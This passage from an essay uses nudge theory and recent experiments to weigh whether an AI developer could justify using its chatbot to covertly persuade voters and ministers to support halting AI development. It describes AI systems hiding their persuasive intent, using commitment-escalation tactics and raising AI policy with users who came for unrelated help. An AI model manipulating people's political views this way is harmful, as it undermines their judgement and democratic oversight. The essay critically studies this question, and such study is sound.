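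Many nudges fit the comparison. In one of Sunstein's examples, Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets round to it. She is glad when the university starts enrolling staff automatically. She had a clear aim beforehand, and the nudge helped her reach it.

Other cases are less clear. One question Sunstein raises is whether to go by people's judgement before or after the nudge. Jonathan, for example, likes talking on the phone while he drives, until vivid warnings put him off. Now he cannot imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings made him worse off by his old preferences but better off by his new ones.

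Neither a person's earlier judgement nor their later one is enough to decide whether persuasion served their good. Suppose a minister opposes a halt on Monday, talks to an AI system on Tuesday and supports a halt on Wednesday. If we go by what she thought on Monday, her new view is a mistake, and we would have to condemn even an honest argument that led her to it. She thinks on Wednesday that the conversation did her good, but she would probably think so even if the system had misled her.

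Sunstein also asks whether the planner should go by people's actual judgements, which may be ignorant or biased, or by the judgements they would make with all the relevant information and no biases. The informed version sounds better, but it is risky when a campaigner applies it, because almost everyone with a strong political opinion believes their opponents would agree with them if they understood the issue properly.

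People also have preferences about their preferences. Ted smokes and wishes he had never started. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad. Sunstein counts this as a success by Ted's own standards, because Ted wanted help with his self-control both before and after the pictures appeared. He thinks such cases are common. When he surveyed about 200 people online, 70 percent said they had some issue with self-control.

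The economist Robert Sugden (2017) criticizes this survey in his reply, *Better off, as judged by themselves*. He points out that a question about any issue of self-control, large or small, in any part of life, is very easy to answer yes to. Its opening words, "Many people believe", are also a nudge. He would rather count the people who use tools to restrain themselves, such as the "panic button" that lets online gamblers lock their own accounts. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users reported about 3,000 locked accounts a week.

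However common these cases are, they do not carry over well to opinions. A smoker can want a cigarette and wish he didn't, but someone who thinks her opinion on AI policy is mistaken has already more or less given it up. The closest equivalent is a person who wishes she took a danger more seriously, or could bear to read about it. An AI system could help her on her own terms if she asked, but few of the people a rescue campaign needs to persuade would ask.

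### How the planner's ends get in

Sugden finds two readings of the standard in Sunstein's explanation of it. In the first, the planner respects each person's judgement of her own welfare, whether or not the planner agrees. In the second, the planner aims to promote the person's welfare, and her judgement counts because she usually knows best. This second reading allows a well-advised planner to overrule her when she doesn't. Sugden thinks planners should have to follow the first.

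When people's choices are inconsistent, it is hard for a planner to decide which choice expresses what they want. Behavioural economists often answer that a person has a stable latent preference underneath her biases, and that a good nudge satisfies it. Sugden argues that psychology gives no grounds for believing in such a preference. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, thinks it hopeless to base public policy on people's "true" preferences even if they exist. For example, a person may want more money for parting with a thing than she would pay to get it. Hausman quotes the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who say that theory gives no correct answer as to which price shows her real preference.

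Hausman believes paternalists rely on a folk theory of well-being, a list of things that are generally good or bad for people. Pain is bad, health is good, and health ordinarily matters more than sweets. Such a list is enough to justify moving the fruit to the front of the cafeteria, though it will sometimes be wrong about an individual. Hausman imagines a customer, Mortimer, who has just lost his job and may need the chocolate cake.

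The folk theory gives campaigners on AI risk one solid premise, that people want to stay alive. It leaves open how much medical progress to give up for a given reduction in the chance of catastrophe, and who should bear the loss. A campaigner who claims that voters "really" want a halt has answered those questions for them, and so is choosing their goals as well as the means of reaching them.

### Six kinds of choice

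Bovens separates six kinds of behaviour that a nudge might correct. In the first four rows of the table, which he finds less worrying, the nudge brings what a person does into line with what she wants overall. In the last two, it steers her toward something she does not believe is in her interest. The examples from AI policy are additions to his list.

| Kind | What the nudge corrects | Example from Bovens | A counterpart in AI policy |
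|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | She has a goal but does not know the way to it | Choosing a retirement plan | A voter wants safer AI but does not know which bill would help |
| Inertia | She puts things off | Never filling in the forms | A supporter of a bill never writes to her representative |
| Akrasia (weakness of will) | She gives in to temptation | Eating cream puffs | A legislator means to read a safety report but keeps choosing easier work |
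| Queasiness | She finds the decision unpleasant to think about | Registering as an organ donor | A voter avoids the subject because extinction upsets her |
| Exception | She believes that a general pattern of regret does not apply to her | Deciding to divorce | An engineer takes a job that most people in his position regret |
| Social Benefits | Her choice is good for her but bad for society | Adding a boat to over-fished waters | A voter who gains from faster AI opposes limits that would protect others |

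A campaign that sent reminders to its own supporters would fall in the first four rows, and the usual defence of nudging would cover it fairly well. The rescue campaign, however, has to win over people who don't share its aim. It asks them to give something up for the safety of everyone, including people in other countries and people not yet born, so it is mostly a case of Social Benefits.

A developer might object that persuading the voter serves her own interests, because a catastrophe would kill her too. On this view, the AI system is like a GPS, showing her a route she doesn't know to something she very much wants. This argument would be strong if the danger were certain, since warning her would then serve her own aims and hardly anyone would mind how the warning was worded. But AI experts disagree about the size of the risk, and voters differ in what they stand to gain. A patient whose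 best hope is a drug that faster AI research might produce could accept a risk that her healthy neighbour would refuse, without either of them being ignorant.

The objection also does not apply to the minister. She is supposed to decide for the country, so whether the decision makes her better off is irrelevant. On Hausman's definition, a policy is paternalistic toward someone if it aims, for that person's benefit, to replace their judgement with the policymaker's on a matter that is properly their own. Whether a company may build a dangerous system is not any single person's own affair. A campaign that changes the minister's mind for the sake of the public may be justified, but not by a defence of paternalism.

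Bovens accepts that the kinds can overlap. Someone who learns about the damage to the fishery may come to care about it, and then only weakness of will keeps her from leaving the boat ashore. A campaign could likewise persuade voters to care more about other people's safety, and a halt would then serve their own aims. But whether the new aims count as the voters' own depends on how the campaign produced them, so the developer can't use those aims to defend its methods.

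### Harm to others and open mandates

Libertarian paternalists have never claimed that the own-judgement standard covers everything. Sunstein (2016), in *As Judged by Themselves*, applies it where only the chooser's welfare is involved, and adds that many nudges aim to reduce harm to other people. Sunstein (2019), in *Back to Mill?*, likewise asks regulators to presume in favour of people's "self-regarding choices", if they are adequately informed. Where others bear the cost, the older principle of John Stuart Mill applies, that society may restrict a person's liberty to protect other people. Governments can then use open mandates such as bans, licences and taxes. (Coercive paternalists would also use bans to protect people from themselves. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, counts them as one of three camps in the present debate, alongside libertarian paternalists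 and antipaternalists.)

A government's power to forbid a company to train a dangerous system doesn't permit a developer to use hidden influence to build support for the ban, though a developer could read it that way. That power belongs to a legislature that has to publish its laws and whose members can lose their seats. A private company never had it, so it cannot defend hidden influence as a milder use of it. Anyone may still argue openly for the ban, since it would seem odd to let a government impose it but let nobody persuade people to want it.

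The availability of mandates also weakens the excuse that nothing else would work. Planners have a reason to nudge people toward pensions, because many of us think it wrong to force adults to save. That objection doesn't apply to forcing a company to stop endangering the public. The rescuer may reply that a mandate isn't available yet, because legislators haven't seen the danger and the campaign is meant to show them. But a law restricting AI would have authority over people who disagree with it partly because the public and its representatives had the chance to decide. If the developer secretly engineered the majority behind the law, the law would lose much of that authority.

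Mill's exception is a better precedent for the rescuer. As Hausman retells it, Mill allowed stopping someone from crossing a dangerous bridge when they could not be warned effectively. The walker did not want to fall into the river, so holding him back served his own purpose. But voters can be warned, and public argument about slowing AI development is already going on. Many of the people a rescue campaign would target have heard the warning and think AI development is safe.

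Bovens also says that people have fewer qualms about a nudge when the problem is more urgent, which gives the rescuer another argument. His examples are a savings plan for Americans, who save less than people in South East Asia, and a healthy cafeteria in Chicago, where obesity is more common than in Paris. Anyone can look up those rates, but with AI the urgency itself is in dispute. A developer who cites urgency to excuse its methods is therefore relying on the conclusion it wants those methods to produce.

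### How a strong persuader creates its own endorsement

The most serious difficulty is that an influence can create the judgement that is supposed to justify it. In one of Sunstein's hard cases, Thomas is ill and unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing how much he has to lose by refusing, and he agrees. If the doctor had instead recommended against it, stressing how much he had to lose by going ahead, he would have agreed to that too. He would be content afterwards in either case, so both recommendations meet the own-judgement standard, and it gives no basis for choosing between them.

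Sunstein accepts this, and says that such cases require some direct inquiry into what is good for people. He still thinks the standard is of some use. Gretchen enjoys the high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria until the employer puts salad and fruit where she will see them first, and then she enjoys those. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the standard. The standard therefore rules out some options, even when it leaves several. Sunstein admits that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

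Gretchen's dislike is a useful check only because the cafeteria might fail to win her over. Some invented numbers show why the strength of the influence matters. Suppose a weak persuader later gets approval from 60 percent of the people it has helped and 20 percent of those it has harmed. The people it helped are three times as likely to approve, so approval is decent evidence that the influence did good. If a much stronger persuader gets approval from 95 percent of both groups, approval is not evidence of either help or harm.

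No published experiment shows an AI system near that limit. Even with the combination of settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, a listener could easily disagree or regret the conversation. But a rescue campaign needs a far stronger persuader, and the more persuasive it was, the less its listeners' later gratitude would prove.

Sugden thinks Sunstein concedes too little. Thomas's judgement of the operation changes depending on whether he focuses on its benefits or its risks. If his judgement depends on the frame, the doctor cannot use it to choose which frame to present. Sugden also doubts that Thomas will stay content. Shortly before surgery, he might read a medical website that frames the operation the opposite way and wish he had refused.

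### Prior consent, the other side and persistence

One remedy is to get people's consent before the influence starts. Bovens sees little to object to when someone arranges her own fridge to help with a diet, chooses a partner who will nudge her, or takes a job at a company that openly describes itself as paternalistic. A minister could similarly ask an AI system to make the best case for a halt, knowing what she was asking for. Her consent would matter a good deal if she gave it before the system had persuaded her of anything. But it would not cover the people her vote would bind.

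A democratic mandate is the equivalent of consent for a whole electorate. Bovens wonders whether a government elected on a nanny-state platform may nudge the minority who never wanted it to interfere with their preferences. AI policy adds a further problem, because a government that used AI to steer political opinion would be shaping the majority that is supposed to authorise it. A government with a mandate to steer diets doesn't change the votes that gave it the mandate by doing so.

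Another repair is to count a person's judgement only after she has heard the other side. Thomas's website suggests how this might work. Before a decision becomes hard to reverse, someone shows her the case against it and checks whether she still endorses it. This breaks the circle better than asking whether she is satisfied, because it gives her a chance to drop a view that rested on one-sided framing. But the opposing case needs an advocate who is independent of the AI system and about as able. If the system supplied that case itself, it could choose weak arguments and leave her more confident than before. Even a fair hearing may not settle what she thinks if her judgement keeps changing with how the choice is framed, as Sugden suspects is true of many choices.

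The last repair is to check whether the new view persists once the influence stops. Bovens applies this test to the cafeteria customer who goes back to ice cream elsewhere. If a voter's support for a halt faded within a month of her last conversation with a chatbot, her new view would fail the test. A campaign that timed its conversations for the week before a vote would be exploiting such short-lived support.

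But persistence doesn't prove much by itself, because successful indoctrination lasts too. Bovens recognizes this. He is comfortable with preferences that people acquire through habit or other non-rational processes when the change serves what they wanted overall, but "slightly nervous" when it doesn't, as in Exception and Social Benefits. Since AI policy belongs mostly with Social Benefits, a campaign would need to make sure people hear the other side, in addition to the delay. A developer who believes that catastrophe is months away will say it doesn't have time for this.

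### Choice Engines

Sunstein's recent work on AI makes the best case that a machine could meet the own-judgement standard. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes Choice Engines, tools that use some information about a person and her preferences to recommend what she should choose. Someone buying a laptop might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on its battery. A language model can do this too. When Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, it gave him a list of breeds that he thought was excellent.

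His argument starts from a weakness of ordinary nudges, which is that they treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people who have no trouble with self-control than on those who do. Some households would pay to stop receiving reports on their energy use. A Choice Engine could help the people who need help and leave the others alone. It could also correct for present bias, giving too little weight to the future, by telling a car buyer that an extra $800 now would save her $8,000 later. Personal tailoring here serves the person's own aims, although it looks sinister in a political campaign.

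Sunstein describes engines that range from offering a simple menu of options, through asking queries such as "are you sure you want to?", to forbidding all but one choice. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that the engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome ignorance and bias. He warns in both works that self-interested people might exploit the engines, and that the engines themselves might deceive or manipulate, so he wants legal safeguards.

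In a political version, a voter tells the engine that she worries about her job, hopes for better cancer treatment and thinks a serious accident is fairly likely. The engine explains what each AI bill before the legislature would do about those concerns. If the explanation is accurate, it helps her find ways to achieve her own goals, which seems hard to object to.

The comparison fails if the engine also recommends an opinion. A laptop buyer finds out within a week whether the battery lasts eight hours, but a voter who supported a halt may never learn what would have happened without one. Her choice also affects other people. In the abstract of the published version of *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) says that engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of the costs they impose on others, and the abstract of *AI Reducing Internalities and Externalities* upholds freedom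 of choice for such costs only "to some extent". An engine that steers people for the sake of others may be a good idea, but it no longer follows the own-judgement standard. Sunstein also imagines engines that the law authorises or requires, and if the law required one for political opinions, the state would be advising voters on how to judge it.

The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists to build AI for human flourishing, objects to the proposal even for consumers. Its essay *Brave New Nudge* points out that somebody has to decide what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference, and that in practice the engine will do it. As a person follows the engine's advice, her tastes adapt to its picture of her, until what she wants and what it recommends are the same. This is the circularity problem again, developing over years of helpful advice. The essay's evidence is weaker than its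 argument. It cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice work and 17 percent lower on an exam without it, but that finding is about skills and provides little evidence about values.

A Choice Engine that serves the voter must be able to advise her to oppose a halt when her concerns point that way. The rescue campaign's system cannot, because its operator has already settled the answer. Sunstein calls a pension engine "fiendish" if it helps the plan's provider and not the workers. A developer trying to save the world deserves a milder word, but its system still steers every voter to the same answer, and the developer has its own stake in AI policy.

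### Deliberative polls as an outside standard

If people's endorsement after a conversation is weak evidence, a standard that the persuader did not produce would help. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes one based on deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The second survey estimates what the public would think after hearing the other side. People who disagree about which way opinion should move may still agree that this process is a fair way to change it.

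Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered 12 topics, half of them about how AI chatbots should behave and the rest about climate and energy, voting reform, taxes and benefits. The researchers recruited 4,088 US participants and assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model, and a control group chatted with it about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

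The models tended to move opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. The association was statistically significant for the general political questions (p = 0.02) and for those on generative AI (p = 0.01), though these p-values don't measure how strong it is. There was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. Of those who discussed the generative AI questions, 43.8 percent said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

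In the deliberative polls, the spread of opinion narrowed and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank. After the AI conversations, the party gap had barely changed and the spread had widened slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a political opponent is less likely to do in person, but they did not test this explanation.

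Hewitt and colleagues give several reasons why developers should not train models to match the polls. Opinion may move the same way for different reasons, so a match doesn't prove that people reasoned well. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and no choice is free of bias. All the data are American, and the idea of fairness behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy. Polls go out of date, especially polls about AI. A model might also draw on information that the citizens in a poll lacked, and would then look worse for informing people better.

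The result gives some support to ordinary chatbots that discuss politics when people ask them to, but very little to a persuasion campaign. A system told to argue for one side might move opinion differently, and an association across 65 proposals doesn't show that the influence was sound on any particular one. None of the proposals was about halting AI development. A developer that believes informed citizens would support a halt could pay an independent organiser to hold a deliberative poll on that question, and promise in advance to publish the result. If support rose, the developer would have evidence for its claim that did not come from its own system, and if support fell, it would have to explain why it still meant to persuade people.

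## Checking whether people can resist

A nudge that helps most people will push others the wrong way. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, call this a general difficulty for the theory, because in any large population some people smoke willingly or prefer tasty food to healthy food, even after considering the risks. The usual answer is that these people can easily refuse the nudge. The third test for an AI persuader is whether the people it talks to can refuse its persuasion just as easily.

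### Why both sides accept the condition

Defenders of nudges want them to be easy to avoid because some people have unusual preferences and the planner may make mistakes. Critics worry about control. They want people to be able to resist because an influence that someone can't resist takes the decision away from her, even if it leaves her better off.

Barton and Grüne-Yanoff describe a scale with rational persuasion at one end, where the listener keeps full control, and coercion at the other. Nudges are supposed to lie in between and leave the person largely in control. Critics doubt that real nudges leave people that much control, but they mostly agree that nudges should.

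Defenders of nudges also want them to work, which makes resistibility an awkward requirement. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, quotes a warning that if planners make a nudge too effective "you might end up worrying about resistibility". Dung argues that weak nudges are harder to justify than strong ones, because a weak nudge does less good and, if secrecy is what makes nudging wrong, is just as wrong. A rescuer could argue by the same reasoning that a stronger persuader would do more good and be no more secret. The objection about resistibility, however, gets more serious as the influence gets stronger.

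### What resisting takes

A person can have the option to refuse but be unable to use it, as when an employee under hypnosis has an opt-out form on her desk. The philosopher Yashar Saghai's account of nudging in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013) therefore has two conditions. The influence must leave the person's options intact, and it must be "substantially noncontrolling". As Barton and Grüne-Yanoff quote him, this means that she "could easily not φ if she did not want to φ", where φ stands for whatever the influencer wants her to do.

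According to Saghai, a person has this ability if she can notice the pressure on her and hold back from what it inclines her to do, and if nothing about the influence or the circumstances makes either much harder. In a reply to his critics, he also rules out influences that weaken these capacities themselves. An employee with a pension form can usually meet these conditions, since she can read it at home and take a week over it, whereas someone chatting with an AI system gets another long message as soon as she replies.

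Saghai was writing about nudges, and his definition needs amending before it can apply to persuasion. An AI system could mislead a minister into wanting a halt and still pass, because she could easily vote against the halt if she didn't want it. A useful test has to go by what she wanted before the conversation. Presumably she wanted to keep her view unless she heard good reason to change it, so we should ask whether she could have kept it if the reasons had been bad.

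Under the amended test, sound arguments don't count as control. A person who follows a mathematician's proof may be unable to keep doubting its conclusion, but nobody thinks the mathematician has taken control of her. Resisting a change in belief therefore means being able to stop, check what one has heard and reject the parts that are wrong.

### Resisting without noticing

In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (2023), the philosophers Gabriel De Marco and Thomas Douglas argue that people can resist a nudge they don't know about. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff think people can't resist an influence they're unaware of, and many writers conclude from this that a nudge must be transparent because it must be resistible. In De Marco and Douglas's main example, a chief executive called Giovanni wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he secretly has the cafeteria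 put them at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, looks for something healthier and takes that. He has easily resisted the nudge, although he doesn't know about it and may have no easy way of finding out.

De Marco and Douglas add the case of Liliana, who is on a diet and is tempted by the snacks, to answer the possible objection that Jacob was never tempted and so had nothing to resist. Liliana reminds herself why she is dieting and that one exception makes the next one easier, then walks on to the till. In another version, she imagines that the chocolate pudding is mud. Both methods work even though she knows nothing about Giovanni's plan.

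One could still object that Liliana resisted the pudding but not the nudge, since she never meant to defy anyone. De Marco and Douglas answer that if resisting required this intention, it would no longer matter much morally whether people could resist. A nudge could be so faint that a woman easily overrode it by acting on her own values, and we would still have to call it hard to resist because she hadn't detected it. They propose that it is enough for a person to act intentionally against what the nudge was meant to achieve. Joe, who ticks a box on his driving licence form to opt out of organ donation, has resisted the default whether or not he knows why the form is designed that way.

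They also doubt that openness usually makes refusing easier. If an employer explains why staff are enrolled in the pension plan by default, the staff may take the explanation as a credible recommendation and find it harder to opt out.

Their argument is convincing for cafeterias. It also avoids the odd result of counting many harmless nudges as hard to resist, which would happen if resisting required knowledge of defaults and framing. De Marco and Douglas suspect that most people know little about either.

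### A persuader that answers back

Liliana's method works partly because nobody argues with her reason for refusing the pudding. If she gave that reason to an AI system, it could suggest a smaller portion, congratulate her on three good weeks or ask whether a diet without exceptions ever lasts. The system can use each reason she gives to choose what to address next, so resisting openly may make its next message more persuasive. She can keep her reasons to herself or end the conversation without knowing who runs the system. But she has little reason to do either if she thinks she is having an honest discussion.

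Jacob has a different advantage, which is that he already knows what he wants. Few voters have had years to form a view on AI policy. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders, the AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 attitude points, against 5.4 among the better informed).

De Marco and Douglas's condition also concerns actions. Joe can tick a box, and a voter can decline to sign a petition, but she can't simply decide to find an argument unconvincing. She has to resist it indirectly, for example by looking up the other side, and she is more likely to do that if she knows the system is trying to change her mind. So their conclusion seems to hold for refusing to do what a chatbot asks, but it seems weaker for keeping a belief the chatbot is trying to change. De Marco and Douglas would probably accept this limit, since they wrote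 only about individual nudges aimed at individual people.

### How strong nudges are

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022), the largest recent survey of nudge experiments, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. For comparison, Dung cites an estimate that an equally large effect on IQ would be about six and a half points. That is a large effect for changes as small as moving some fruit or rewording a letter.

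The average is probably much too high, because researchers are more likely to publish studies in which the nudge worked. Mertens and colleagues detected a moderate bias, and correcting for it lowered their average to 0.31. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged the bias severe. They combined several models of how it might arise, giving most weight to those that best predicted the data. The average fell to 0.04, with a credible interval from 0 to 0.14. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, it was 0.11.

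The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is a little stronger than their results. On the full data, the evidence favours neither an average effect nor its absence, and the most precise estimates give weak evidence for an effect. They found strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that give information, but the evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of the choice. Effects also varied a good deal within most groups, so some nudges may work well even where the average is close to zero. The research-methods blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different results at all.

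In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem of unpublished failures by collecting all 126 trials directly from two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test nudges for government agencies. The trials covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of academic studies. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the gap. When they asked people to predict the nudge units' results, most guessed too high, but those who worked with nudges were almost exactly right.

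Later work has not restored the old average. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58 standard deviations, but from only 14 effects and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025), which covers messages that tell people what others do about their health, again found too many positive results among the less precise studies. The 447 effects are still disputed, and Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) discussed them again this September.

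De Ridder, Feitsma and colleagues (2020) argue in *Simple nudges that are not so easy* that nudges depend heavily on the right conditions, so the risk of governments manipulating people with them is far lower than critics had assumed. By the same reasoning, an influence that works reliably on most people is more worrying.

### How strong AI persuasion is

The comparison with expert humans covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, winners of an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers. Most competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also got about eight hours of paid research time. In the first two experiments, AI moved people an average of 13.9 attitude points relative to a control conversation, while the debaters moved them 8.3 points. The canvassers,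 in a third experiment, moved people 6.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

A fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with a British canvassing firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. Participants talked with one of its canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective compares these two increases, not the total amounts people gave.

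The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The slowed AI could still adapt to each reply, as the debaters could, so adaptation alone can't explain why the unslowed AI did better.

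This may have happened because people heard less evidence, since the slowed AI made fewer factual claims. Or people may have had more time to think of objections, in which case the faster AI had been undermining the capacities that Saghai thinks people need.

The follow-up results count somewhat against the second reading, because opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Still, both effects had mostly faded, and about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

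Campaigns need people to act as well as to change their attitudes. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and pig welfare. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign and to hide that it was persuading them. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant entered a name and email address and completed every step. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

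The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was statistically significant. With so few conditions, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but Hackenburg and colleagues also found other signs that different things drove the two effects. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

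The finding that AI persuasion works mainly through facts gives its defenders only limited reassurance, because it was about attitudes rather than actions. One strategy that got more signatures than facts did was commitment escalation, which raised signing by 20.6 points. The model leads a person from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge, so that signing seems the only consistent thing to do. For example, it might ask someone whether she likes woodland, then whether she wants it protected, and only then mention a petition about trees. She can easily notice the final request, but she may not notice that the earlier questions were preparing her for it.

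### A comparison on one measure

The fairest common measure is the share of people who did what the influencer wanted, minus the share who did so in a comparison group. Petition signing fits this measure, but attitude points and pence donated don't. For scale, the table also includes the rise Thaler and Sunstein cite in initial pension membership under automatic enrolment.

| Influence | Whose behaviour it measures | Extra people acting, per 100 |
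|---|---|---|
| Automatic pension enrolment | Employees in one study | 37 |
| Nudges in academic journals (DellaVigna and Linos) | Participants in published trials | 8.7 |
| Nudges by government nudge units (DellaVigna and Linos) | Participants in all trials by two units | 1.4 |
| AI conversation, first petition experiment (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Paid participants who agreed to chat | 12.8 |
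| AI conversation, second petition experiment (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Paid participants who agreed to chat | 19.7 |

At face value, an AI conversation is 9 to 14 times as strong as the average government nudge and about half as strong as a very good default. But the comparison depends heavily on the measure. The second petition experiment raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 standard deviations, well below the uncorrected average for nudges, so someone who wanted AI persuasion to look weak could quote that number instead.

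The comparison also favours AI because everyone in the petition experiments had already agreed to talk. Suppose a campaign contacts 1,000 people. An average nudge from a government unit would get 14 more of them to act. To match that, a chatbot would need to talk to about 71 of them (7 percent) if its conversations were as effective as those in the second experiment, or about 109 (11 percent) if they were only as effective as those in the first. If fewer people were willing to talk, the chatbot would do worse than the nudge.

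Nobody knows what share would agree. The participants in all these experiments were paid for their time, and few people are likely to give a political campaign's chatbot several minutes without pay. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online platforms also control who can contact their users, and that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

Other features of the experiments make it hard to predict what a campaign would achieve. For the comparison with expert humans, the debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best. All the conversations were in text, between strangers. Experienced politicians or people's own friends might do better against AI than the experts did. People give up nothing by signing a petition and very little by giving away part of an unexpected pound, so we can't infer much from either about how they would vote. One petition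 opposed facial recognition, but none was for limiting AI development.

The developer of a popular chatbot would have much less trouble reaching people. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A developer could have its system raise AI policy with people who had come for help with a recipe or a tax form. Those people would never have agreed to hear a campaign, so they would be less likely to be on their guard.

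### Why a large effect does not settle the question

An influence can move most people even when they are able to resist it. A fire alarm empties almost the whole building because it gives people an excellent reason to leave, but they could have stayed. Good arguments about AI risk might also move many people, and it would be wrong to count that against the arguments. The largest effect in the table comes from a pension default, which any employee could undo with a form.

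De Marco and Douglas are not convinced by philosophers who treat a nudge's effectiveness as a sign that people can't easily resist it, and the petition results suggest why. An increase of 19.7 percentage points means about one person in five signed who otherwise would not have. The people who turned the chatbot down could resist it, but we can't infer from this whether those who signed could have. A small effect doesn't prove that people can resist, either. If a subliminal message changed the behaviour of one viewer in a hundred, that viewer might have been unable to resist it.

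The effect on signing was mainly among people who already supported the cause, while the effect on attitudes was mainly among those who did not. A supporter who signs is acting in line with her own views, much like an employee who had always meant to join the pension plan. This makes the 19.7-point effect less alarming, but also less useful to a rescuer, who has to win over people who disagree.

### What evidence would show that people could not resist

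Researchers could test Saghai's condition "if she did not want to" most directly by giving people a reason not to want to sign the petition. They could promise participants £5 for leaving it unsigned and then let the AI try to persuade them. If many signed anyway and later said they wished they had kept the money, that would be good evidence that they couldn't easily refuse. If almost nobody signed, the request would be resistible, at least for people who have decided in advance to refuse.

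A test for beliefs needs questions with known answers, because participants could otherwise earn the money by hiding a change of mind. The AI would argue for the wrong answer, and participants would earn more for giving the right one. People who are able to resist should do so more often as the reward rises. If they kept accepting the wrong answer no matter how large the reward, even with time to check, the system would be overpowering their judgement. Repeating the test with the same messages delivered more slowly would show whether speed is part of the problem.

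In the comparison with expert humans, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who were good at rejecting bad arguments should have responded more to the accurate ones. This is only a correlation, and the participants had no reason to be suspicious. But it suggests that people who can easily refuse a chatbot's request may still be poor at judging its claims, which is the kind of resistance that matters most for beliefs.

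This test has to be applied to individuals as well as averages, because Saghai's definition is about what a particular person can do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, so it was not confined to a few gullible people. But their participants had all volunteered for online surveys, and a campaign would also reach people who are lonely, frightened or confused. To pass the test, a campaign would have to look for the people who found its system hardest to refuse and stop contacting them.

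On present evidence, ordinary AI persuasion probably passes the easier part of the test. About half of the initial opponents did not change sides, most of the change in attitudes faded within months, and anyone outside a paid experiment can close the window. The rescue proposal is harder to defend because it depends on a far stronger persuader. Its supporters could justify the extra strength if it came entirely from better arguments, but not if it came from speed, volume or pressure.

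### Resisting alone and being outvoted

Even if every voter could resist, that would not protect people in the way Thaler and Sunstein intended. An employee who leaves the pension plan keeps her money and escapes the planner's mistake. But a voter who sees through a campaign for a halt still has to live under the law if the campaign persuades enough other people. If a mistaken halt delays a medicine she needs, she will go without it even if the chatbot never persuaded her.

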